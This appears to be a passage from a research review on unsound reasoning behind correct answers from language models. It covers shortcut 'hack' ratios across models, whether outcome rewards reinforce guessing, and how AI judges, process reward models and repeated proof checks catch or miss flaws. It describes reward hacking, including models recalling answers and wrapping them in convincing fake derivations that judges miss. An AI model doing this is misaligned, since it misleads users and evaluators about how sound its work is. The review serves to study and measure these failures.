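GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models, but after the adjustment it ranks third, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's position is less certain than Kimi's because Gemini was one of the three judges. No judge voted on its own solutions, so flagging a Gemini solution required votes from both of the other judges, while flagging a GPT-5.5 solution required votes from any two of the three.

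Weaker models generally took more shortcuts but gained less from them. The panel flagged 60.4% of GPT-4.1's solutions for shortcuts, and only 7% of those had the right answer. Claude Opus 4.7 took far fewer shortcuts, but its solutions that used them were right slightly more often than its other solutions.

These figures include some sound reasoning, such as the search for six consecutive primes, and exclude honest mistakes, so they only approximate how often reasoning is unsound. Ren and colleagues call them lower bounds because their judges missed more hacks than they falsely reported in an expert-labelled sample. But hacks were common in that sample. Where hacks are rare, false reports could outnumber misses, so the figures are less certain to be lower bounds for the models with the lowest ratios.

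### What happens when shortcuts are forbidden

A model may guess because it can't derive the answer, or because guessing is easier. Ren and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by telling three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) not to take shortcuts on a set of competition and HLE problems. They wrote four versions of the instruction:

- The ban list names the forbidden strategies, such as extrapolating from small cases.
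- The necessity version gives credit only for reasoning that proves the answer must be what it is.
- The guardrail version explains the grading rule but allows an exhaustive search where that is the intended method.
- The pre-commitment version makes the model name its method before it starts, then label each key step as derived or guessed.

All four let the model state that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The researchers counted this as abstaining.

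| Instruction | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Correct but flagged | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Ban list | 38.3% | 34.8% | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commitment | 33.3% | 31.3% | 2.0% | 22.5% |

Pre-commitment had the strongest effect, lowering accuracy by 8.2 points but derivation-adjusted accuracy by only 3.4. Ren and colleagues reason that if the models could have derived the answers they were guessing, forbidding guesses would have produced more derivations and raised the adjusted score. Instead, most of the flagged answers disappeared, which suggests that the models were mostly guessing on problems they could not otherwise solve.

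The instruction also reduced the number of correct answers reached by sound reasoning. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from flagged solutions and 3.4 from solutions of the kind the panel would have accepted. In physics, where few correct answers had depended on shortcuts, accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.2% and derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%, so most of the lost answers were soundly reasoned. Across all subjects, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.2 points of derivation-adjusted accuracy, while Gemini lost 0.6.

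In mathematics, the instruction worked more as intended: accuracy fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, but derivation-adjusted accuracy fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%. The results were less favourable on what the paper's introduction calls a challenging mathematics subset, where accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3% and derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 35.2%.

On easier problems, forbidding shortcuts sometimes improved the reasoning. Derivation-adjusted accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under the necessity instruction, which suggests that the models had been guessing some answers they could have derived. The nearly flat average therefore combines problems where models switched to a derivation with problems where they gave up unnecessarily.

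For practical use, the guardrail instruction looks like the best compromise. It removed about a third of the correct-but-flagged answers without lowering derivation-adjusted accuracy. Abstaining also replaces wrong answers, a benefit that neither score measures. Under pre-commitment, wrong answers fell from 58.5% to 44.2% of the total. The researchers based the instructions and the judges on the same expert labels, so under all four versions some solutions may have escaped flagging because the models presented their shortcuts better.

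### Why the counts differ

The measured rate of unsound reasoning depends heavily on how strictly the solutions are marked, even when the solutions are the same. Yeadon and colleagues examined 154 correct answers to physics questions from HLE, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found a false statement in 24 (15.6%). In eight of these, the model later repaired or abandoned the line of thought containing the error. In another seven the error was in a side remark, and in seven more it was a mathematical slip that left the answer unchanged. The argument for the answer failed in only two of the 154.

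In one of those two, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but gave the wrong reason, that the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is a different quantity from frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), which introduces a mathematics benchmark, also reports a low figure. Annotators scored reasoning mainly on how many of the expected steps a solution covered, which was worth up to 7 points. Of the 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 scored 3 or less for their reasoning. This count leaves out solutions with less serious flaws.

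| Study | Correct answers | What counts as a fault | Share at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154, three models | The argument for the answer fails | 1.3% |
| *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* | 996, several models | Very low score for the reasoning | 6.6% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154, three models | Any false statement | 15.6% |
| Ren and colleagues | GPT-5.5 only | A shortcut past the tested skill | 21.0% |
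| Yuan and colleagues | 403, Qwen3-4B | Any of six kinds of flaw | 37.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | 117, two models | Any step that does not follow | 50.4% |
| Sheng and colleagues | 125, o1 only | Any gap, generalisation from examples, improper approximation or miscalculation | 87.2% |

Strictness can't explain the whole range, because the studies also used different problems and models. Within single studies, harder problems generally produce more unsound solutions, since a model is more likely to guess an answer it can't derive.

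The form of the answer also matters. Ren and colleagues found hack ratios ranging from 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark, to 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE, even though PHYBench is among the hardest sets they used. They suggest that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than the formulas some benchmarks require, but they did not test this separately from other differences. On the inequality problems that ask for a relation between two expressions, always giving the most common answer would be right 26% of the time. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, which may partly explain their low count.

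Some samples also contain more unsound solutions by design, including Yuan and colleagues' challenge set and the sample that Ren and colleagues gave to experts. The experts judged 35.2% of the solutions to be hacks, but that figure isn't an estimate of how common hacks are, because Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that an AI judge had already flagged.

Errors in the answer key can also distort a count. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from HLE and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. When the key is wrong, a sound solution counts as incorrect and drops out of the calculation, while a solution that makes the same mistake as the key counts as correct. Both effects raise the apparent share of correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues corrected the keys for the questions they kept, so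 their count largely avoids this problem.

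## Does rewarding only final answers teach unsound reasoning?

Counting a model's unsound solutions does not show whether outcome rewards taught it to reason unsoundly or whether it learned to do so earlier and never stopped.

The case against outcome rewards is that a lucky guess receives as much reward as a proof. From this, Ren and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that guess-and-check is a rational policy under such rewards. Suppose a model can't derive an answer but has a 5% chance of guessing it. Giving up gets no reward, while guessing gets 0.05 on average, so training should favour the guess. However, this argument compares guessing only with giving up. If the model could derive the answer 60% of the time, the same reward would favour the derivation. The case for outcome rewards is that sound reasoning usually succeeds more often than guessing, so rewarding right answers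 indirectly rewards sound reasoning.

### The first controlled comparison

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome feedback with process feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They started from a 70-billion-parameter language model. For outcome feedback, they prompted it with five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. Annotators then looked for mistakes in each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

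| Training | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among correct answers | The same, when a reward model picks the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 23.5% | 19.8% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome feedback | 20.2% | 12.1% | 3.7% |

The first two models were about equally accurate, but the one trained on outcomes made more reasoning errors. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if it counted only errors that both annotators marked, and 31.7% if it counted errors that either marked.

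This result does not show that outcome feedback made the reasoning worse, because Uesato and colleagues did not measure the prompted model's reasoning errors before training. The third row is the closest to a before-and-after test. Adding outcome feedback to a model already trained to imitate human solutions raised its error rate from 11.4% to 12.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant. When a reward model picked the solutions, the rate fell slightly.

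Uesato and colleagues also found evidence that favours outcome feedback. They trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but the labels it was trained on only 77%. They suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. When they used the model's scores to select solutions for training, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the model's own training labels were based only on final answers. They warn that this may not hold in subjects where wrong steps lead to right answers more often.

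### A theorem about the average solution

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a mathematical argument that GRPO favours sound reasoning. For a given problem, let p be the share of the policy's solutions that are sound. Let α be the probability that a sound solution reaches the right answer, and β the probability that an unsound one does. For a large group of solutions, the expected advantages are:

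- Sound solutions: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- Unsound solutions: −p(α − β)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The theorem's main premise is that α is greater than β, which makes the first advantage positive and the second negative. On average, training therefore makes sound solutions more likely.

For example, suppose that 30% of solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the correct answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, and the standard deviation is √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.50. Sound solutions therefore score above the mean on average, and unsound ones below it. Swapping the two success rates reverses this.

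| Success rate, sound | Success rate, unsound | Mean reward | Expected advantage, sound | Expected advantage, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.81 | +0.35 |

In the first case, an unsound solution with the right answer still gets an advantage of +0.90, the same as a sound one. The average advantage of unsound solutions is negative only because 60% of them give a wrong answer and get −1.11. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the complaint that outcome rewards reinforce lucky right answers.

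The average can also hide a successful shortcut. Suppose 20% of all solutions use an unsound shortcut that succeeds 80% of the time, and another 50% contain various blunders and succeed 24% of the time. Together, these unsound solutions make up 70% of the total and still succeed 40% of the time, so the theorem still applies. But the shortcut has an expected advantage of (0.80 − 0.55)/0.50, or about +0.50, so training makes both the shortcut and sound reasoning more likely and the blunders less likely.

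Wen and colleagues accept that their premise can fail. A model may have learned falsehoods in earlier training that happen to lead to right answers, and outcome rewards could then reinforce them. The theorem also covers only the problems used in training, so it does not guarantee that better reasoning will carry over to new ones.

Whether a model can take shortcuts depends partly on the task. It can guess the short numerical answer to a competition problem without working through the steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a simple one-layer model that has to follow a path through a graph, which it cannot do without writing out intermediate steps. They proved that outcome rewards lead the model to a correct step-by-step method if the training data contain enough easy examples with short paths. Learning becomes infeasible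 as those examples vanish from the data.

### What happens during training

Wen and colleagues developed their argument to explain why models trained with outcome rewards do better than their untrained versions on a single attempt, but the untrained versions often catch up when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained models' extra successes were guesses.

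They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which, like Yuan and colleagues' Verified Pass@N, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge accepts the reasoning. If D of G sampled solutions meet both conditions, the probability that a random selection of K solutions includes at least one of them is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

Suppose a model writes four solutions. Two have the right answer, and one of those two also has accepted reasoning. Five of the six possible pairs include a right answer, so Pass@2 is 83%. Only three include the accepted solution, so CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

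Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on outcome rewards using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained version had a higher CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the share of correct answers with accepted reasoning rose from the first steps.

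These results depend on the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, changed one number in the middle of each of 720 solutions with correct answers. The same judge accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. The judge might still notice when a model leaves out a derivation, so the earlier results are better evidence of fewer glaring faults than of fewer subtle ones. Wen and colleagues themselves mention that the gains during training could instead come from the model learning to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors.

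In the conference version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a test that relies less on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate solutions from different stages of the reinforcement learning. Copies trained on later solutions were more accurate, and those trained on solutions from the fully trained model were almost as accurate as that model. The later solutions were evidently better teaching material, but accuracy on final answers measures sound reasoning only indirectly.

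The same version also reports a limit of outcome rewards. After 400 training steps, the model reached the correct answer on almost every attempt at most of the training problems it had mastered. Yet on a typical one, the judge still rejected the reasoning in about 30% of the solutions with correct answers. Unsound solutions to these problems must have been reaching the correct answer almost as often as sound ones, so α and β were nearly equal. Wen and colleagues had expected the gap between them to widen during training. Once every solution in a group has the correct answer, all the advantages are zero, so training on that problem can no longer remove the flaws.

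In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar level of unsound reasoning, but it did not fall during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcome rewards and used a larger model to look for flaws in its reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, while the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. When that share is constant, sound and unsound successes both become more common as accuracy rises, as in the example with the shortcut. If accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, for example, sound successes would grow from 14% to 35% of all solutions and unsound ones from 6% to 15%.

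Ding and colleagues see correct answers reached through flawed reasoning as useful early in training, because they help a model make progress on problems it cannot yet solve properly. When the researchers penalised such answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first but ended higher. Rewarding only final answers had therefore left even those answers less accurate than they could have been.

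Outcome training can also raise accuracy without making the written reasoning more useful. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles outside mathematics. On 19 tasks, the model's answers came to depend less on its written reasoning. On 17 tasks, another model became less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the rewards did little to favor better reasoning.

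A model can reach right answers through invalid reasoning even if it was never rewarded for its final answers. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial word problems, using only valid worked solutions. A program could check every step the model wrote. On problems of the kind it had trained on, right answers almost always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest test problems, which needed 23 operations compared with at most 15 in training, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid reasoning. Over half of these invalid solutions had no arithmetic or formatting errors but used the wrong quantities. A high rate of unsound reasoning on hard problems is therefore weak evidence that outcome rewards teach it, unless researchers also measure the rate before training with those rewards.

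### When shortcuts succeed more often

The theorem's premise would fail on problems where shortcuts succeed more often than sound reasoning. Planted loopholes can create this situation, since copying a leaked answer almost always works. Ren and colleagues also found signs of it on ordinary benchmarks, where Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max were right more often when they took a shortcut than when they didn't. The difference can be calculated from the paper's published rates.

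| Model | Correct when the judges flagged a shortcut | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.4% | 14.3% |

The same calculation gives 48.1% and 45.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it gave no response to 22.7% of the problems. Shortcuts succeeded less often for the other eight of the eleven models. With about 320 solutions per model, differences as small as those for Claude and Qwen could easily be due to chance.

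Ren and colleagues took these measurements during evaluation, when the models earned no reward. These measurements are evidence about whether the premise is realistic for strong models, but they don't refute the theorem, which only describes what happens when the premise holds. The theorem also compares sound and unsound solutions to the same problem, while these figures combine many problems. If a model takes shortcuts mainly on hard problems, the combined figures make its shortcuts look less effective than they are. Some of the flagged solutions are also sound, such as the search for six primes.

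Successful shortcuts may come from memory. The recall test by Yuan and colleagues suggests this, with recall rates of 83% for Miracle Steps and 63% for other unsound solutions. Rates across the four benchmarks ranged from 33% to 73%. The result is only a correlation, and it may rest on very few cases. Their list of flaws includes only 21 Miracle Steps, so if the test used those, the 20-point difference amounts to about four solutions.

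Even if the model remembered the answers, the test would not show that outcome rewards taught it to rely on memory. Yuan and colleagues tested the model only after training it with those rewards, and it could have seen the answers earlier, in the text it originally learned from. Running the same test before and after the reward training would help separate these explanations.

### Successive versions of the same models

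If outcome rewards steadily taught models to take shortcuts, we might expect newer models to take more of them. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions of three model families on 289 problems. Each family was graded by a single judge from outside that family, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Family | Versions, oldest to newest | Hack ratio |
|---|---|---|
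| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

The ratio fell with every new version except Claude Opus 4.8. Ren and colleagues infer that current training methods reduce some kinds of shortcut without eliminating them. The comparison can't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because successive versions differ in many other ways.

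Greater ability may explain much of the decline in hack ratios, since a more capable model can derive answers that a weaker one would have to guess. The GPT and Gemini models became more accurate as their hack ratios fell. Claude Opus 4.8, the exception to the decline, also fits this explanation. It answered 34.0% of the main set of problems correctly, compared with 42.0% for Opus 4.7, while the hack ratio rose from 20.9% to 38.2%.

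## How well can a checker find flaws by reading the solution?

Many of the counts above rely on an AI model that read solutions and flagged the unsound ones. Researchers measure how often such a checker misses unsound solutions or wrongly flags sound ones by having human experts judge the same solutions. In mathematics, the better checkers have caught between about three quarters and nearly all of the solutions that experts judged unsound, and have wrongly flagged roughly one in six of those that experts judged sound.

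### Checking one step at a time

A judge that reads a long solution in one go may pass over a bad step. Guo and colleagues therefore built ParaStepVerifier, which examines each step separately:

1. It splits the solution into steps, merging very short ones with their neighbours.
2. For each step, it gives a language model the problem and the whole solution, and asks whether that step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The later steps only show where the argument is going.
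3. The model looks for guesses, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other fallacies. Calculation errors are not on the list, because other software can often catch them.
4. It accepts the solution only if every step passes.

Let V be 1 if a step passes and 0 if it fails, given the problem P and the steps before it. The verdict on a solution S with steps s₁ to sₙ is then the product

Correct(S) = V(s₁ | P) × V(s₂ | P, s₁) × … × V(sₙ | P, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

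so a single failed step makes the whole product 0.

The researchers score a checker by F1, which combines precision (the share of its flags that are right) with recall (the share of unsound solutions it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the 204 solutions, Gemini-2.0-flash, a fast and cheap Google model, had an F1 of 75.89% when it read each solution once and 83.39% when it checked every step within ParaStepVerifier. This raised the cost from $0.37 to $0.97. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 83.26% in a single reading, but cost $9.32.

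Most of the gain came from the list of errors, which the single-reading judge did not have. With the list in its prompt, Gemini-2.0-flash scored 82.78% in one reading. The effect is clearest on the 56 solutions from OpenMathReasoning, 26 of which the annotators considered unsound. The published scores for that set are enough to calculate how many sound and unsound solutions the model flagged.

| Method | Unsound solutions caught (of 26) | Sound solutions flagged (of 30) | F1 |
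|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 16 | 9 | 62.7% |
| Step by step | 16 | 11 | 60.4% |
| One reading, with the error list | 22 | 12 | 73.3% |
| Step by step, with the error list (ParaStepVerifier) | 22 | 10 | 75.9% |
| Flagging everything | 26 | 30 | 63.4% |

With the list, six more flawed solutions were caught. Splitting the solution into steps then removed two false alarms. The last row shows that an F1 score means little without a baseline, since flagging every solution would have beaten the ordinary judge. Flagging every solution would have scored 100% on the IMO problems with definite answers, because none of those solutions was sound.

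Splitting helped some other models more. With the error list already in the prompt, splitting raised QwQ-32B's overall score from 66.67% to 74.29% and Qwen3-32B's from 77.05% to 82.63%.

If every step must pass, longer sound solutions are more likely to be rejected. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. A sound solution with n steps then passes with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is about 90% for five steps, the average in this dataset, but only 67% for 20 steps and 36% for 50. Splitting the same argument into more steps would therefore produce more false alarms. In practice, a checker may object to the same habit several times in one solution, in which case its false alarms would fall on fewer solutions than this calculation suggests.

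False alarms can also make a checker look better at finding flaws than it is. Suppose a 20-step solution has one bad step, which the checker recognises 60% of the time, and the checker wrongly objects to each of the 19 sound steps 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, it rejects the solution 1 − 0.4 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 73%, of the time. The extra 13 percentage points are cases where it missed the bad step but objected to a sound one.

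### How a process reward model scores steps

A process reward model (PRM) gives each step a probability instead of a yes or no. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label steps in model-written solutions to problems from MATH. The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A positive step was correct and made progress, a neutral one was correct but made none, and a negative one was wrong or unreasonable. For nearly all the data, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. The researchers then trained a language model to predict the label at the end of each step.

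*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training objective, which is to make the labelled position of the first error as probable as possible. If the PRM gives step t a probability rₜ of being correct, the probability that the first error is at step j is

P(first error at j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

When the first error is in step 3, for example, training raises r₁ and r₂, lowers r₃, and ignores all later steps. It is unclear whether step 4 is correct if it follows correctly from a false step 3, and ignoring later steps avoids this question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it leads towards a solution.

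Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities, which favours short solutions. A solution with twenty steps at 0.98 each scores 0.67, while one with four steps at 0.99 and a doubtful step at 0.75 scores 0.72. Using the lowest step score instead would favour the longer solution, by 0.98 to 0.75. The choice made little difference in their test, where the PRM picked one of 1,860 attempts at each problem. Its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

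That test measures how well a PRM finds right answers, not how well it detects unsound solutions whose answers are right. The training data weren't designed for detecting such solutions either. The researchers mostly gave the labellers solutions that had wrong answers but high ratings from an earlier version of the PRM, because the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Only about 14% of the solutions in the dataset ended correctly, so the PRM learned mainly from errors that led to a wrong answer.

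The PRM missed even some of those errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and the PRM accepted the count. The correct count is ten, because after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him and can return either.

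A smaller experiment in the same paper does bear on unsound reasoning. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label training data for small reward models that judge a whole solution at once. Some of the small models learned to predict whether the large PRM accepted every step, and others whether the final answer was right. The models trained on the PRM's judgments were noticeably better at picking solutions with right answers. The researchers attribute the difference to the answer check, which had labelled solutions with right answers but unsound reasoning as good examples.

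Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic ones. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a common method in which a model completes the solution from a given step, and the accuracy of the final answers serves as the label for that step. This method has the same weakness as the outcome reward, because an invalid step that tends to lead to the right answer gets a good label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions a recent alternative in which formal verification tools supply the labels.

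The most direct evidence on PRMs comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, where Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter PRM on finding correct-but-unsound solutions. Its F1 was only about 0.38, even at its best cut-off score. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, reached about 0.55 when prompted with a list of flaws to look for. Other PRMs may do better. Some newer ones, such as those in *ScalePRM* (2025), write out a reason before each verdict, which makes them much like judges.

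### Two judges compared with human experts

Two studies give enough detail to count both kinds of error. Yuan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human annotators on 859 solutions, all with the right answer. Ren and colleagues compared their three-model panel with subject experts on 293 solutions, but counted only shortcuts that avoid the skill being tested, not flaws in general. The last column below is calculated from the rates both studies report for mathematics.

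| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel, all subjects | Panel, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound solutions or hacks caught | 295 of 304 (97%) | 63 of 103 (61%) | 34 of 45 (76%) |
| Sound or clean solutions wrongly flagged | 93 of 555 (17%) | 32 of 190 (17%) | 9 of 53 (17%) |
| Flags that were right | 295 of 388 (76%) | 63 of 95 (66%) | 34 of 43 (79%) |

The panel and Gemini have almost identical false alarm rates, so they differ mainly in how many hacks they miss. In mathematics, the panel's flags were right about as often as Gemini's. Overall, the panel's flags were right less often, mostly because of chemistry, where it caught only 14 of 32 hacks and wrongly flagged 16 of 65 clean solutions.

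About one in four of the solutions that Yuan and colleagues' judge, Gemini, flagged as flawed were sound. They conclude from its 98.1% precision that it makes "very few spurious accusations", but that figure is the share of passed solutions that were sound (462 of 471).

How far to trust a flag also depends on how common unsound solutions are. On MATH, Gemini caught all 44 unsound solutions but also flagged 50 of the 272 sound ones, so only 47% of its flags were right. On OlympiadBench, with a similar false alarm rate, 87% were right, because more than half of the solutions there were unsound. If u is the unsound share, c the share of unsound solutions that the judge catches and f its false alarm rate, then

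share of flags that are right = c × u / (c × u + f × (1 − u))

Yeadon and colleagues found that the argument failed in only 1.3% of the correct physics answers they examined. If Gemini checked such a set with its overall error rates, only about 7% of the answers it flagged would have flawed arguments.

False alarms also distort counts based on a checker's verdicts alone. On MATH, Gemini flagged 30% of the solutions, about twice the 14% that were unsound.

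### Why the panel missed more

Gemini had an easier task than the panel. It marked a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions to school, competition and olympiad problems, and its prompt included the right answer and descriptions of six kinds of flaw. The prompt also asked it to report anything "imprecise", which encourages a judge to flag too much. The panel worked without the right answers, marking solutions by models as capable as its own members to olympiad-level and HLE problems.

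Ren and colleagues found that AI judges often miss a hack when spotting it requires redoing expert work, such as calculating the composition of rival chemical compounds. They think the AI judge assesses whether the text looks like a derivation, while the experts check whether the model did the essential work. In many of the missed hacks, the model recalled an answer or formula and then surrounded it with convincing analysis. The false alarms included honest errors that the judge mistook for fabrication and complete case-by-case arguments that it mistook for blind search.

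A shortcut is also harder to find than a false statement. If a model correctly recalls a formula it was supposed to derive, every sentence in the solution may be true. The judge then has to decide what the problem was meant to test, and capable models disagree about that. On a shared sample, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.4% of solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. Under the strictest version of the instructions, GPT-5.2 flagged 73%. The researchers therefore used a majority vote and gave GPT-5.2 an earlier, less strict version.

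### How far to trust these error rates

Both comparisons treat the human labels as correct. In the study by Ren and colleagues, a single expert labelled each solution and later reviewed their own labels. We don't know how often a second expert would have agreed, so some of the panel's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The experts marked some cases as borderline, and about 3% of the problems were defective, for example because the reference answer was wrong. The annotators who checked Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from a list of flaws that Gemini had drafted, and they could consult language models. Both the list and the models may have brought the annotators' verdicts closer to the judge's.

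The choice of sample matters too. Solutions that an earlier AI auditor had flagged made up over a third of the sample that Ren and colleagues gave to experts. In physics, the experts confirmed 15 of the 28 flagged solutions as hacks and found another 12 among the 72 that the auditor had passed. It had therefore caught 15 of 27, or 56%. But it flagged only about 13% of all physics solutions by the three strongest models. Applying the experts' findings to that mix gives an estimate of the true hack ratio:

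0.13 × 15/28 + 0.87 × 12/72 ≈ 0.07 + 0.145 ≈ 21.5%

On this estimate, the auditor caught only about a third of the physics hacks. The panel's overall catch rate of 61% comes from the same sample and may be too high for the same reason.

No model judges its own work, and all the solutions that the experts labelled came from the three models on the panel. Flagging one of these solutions therefore required both of the remaining judges' votes. All three judges vote on the other eight models' solutions, so the panel will probably flag those more readily, with fewer misses but more false alarms than the test suggests.

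The closest thing to a test of the three-vote version is a trial in which the models could also vote on their own solutions. Agreement with the experts rose from 75.4% to 77.7%. The researchers still kept the ban on models voting on their own solutions because they mainly wanted to compare models. GPT-5.2, for example, flagged 35.3% of its own solutions but 41.9% of other models'.

### Reading a proof several times

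The grade of a proof depends entirely on the checker, and one reading often misses a subtle error. A majority vote over several readings hardly helps, because most of them miss the same error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes rejecting a proof if any reading finds a flaw.

Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of finding a particular error, independently of the others. At least five of eight readings will find it only about 6% of the time, but at least one will find it 94% of the time. However, rejecting a proof if any reading finds an error also rejects more sound proofs, as does requiring every step to pass. If each reading has a 2% chance of rejecting a sound proof, at least one of the eight will reject it about 15% of the time.

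The most effective version reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of sound proofs that the model accepted from 92% to 86%.

Kong, Wu and colleagues applied the rule to undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs and 1,200 repaired ones. Their final checker accepts a proof only if it judges the proof valid in all eight independent readings. They report balanced F1, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of valid proofs accepted and b is the share of invalid proofs rejected.

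| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Trained checker, one reading | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Trained checker, all eight must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |

The eight-reading rule cut misses from 23.0% to 15.0% and raised false alarms from 18.6% to 20.6%. If the readings had been independent, a false alarm rate of 18.6% per reading would have grown to about 81% over eight, and misses would have almost disappeared. The small changes show that the readings mostly agree. If the checker misjudges a proof once, it tends to misjudge it every time. Repeated readings therefore add fewer false alarms than independent readings would, but they also find fewer new errors.

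Most of the lead over GPT-5.5 came from training, since the trained checker was already 8.5 points ahead with one reading. The trained checker also had an advantage because its training data included other proofs of problems from the same benchmark. The test set had only 94 proofs, so a two-point rise in false alarms amounts to one or two proofs.

On the full set of 888 proofs, models without this training made different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. It wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

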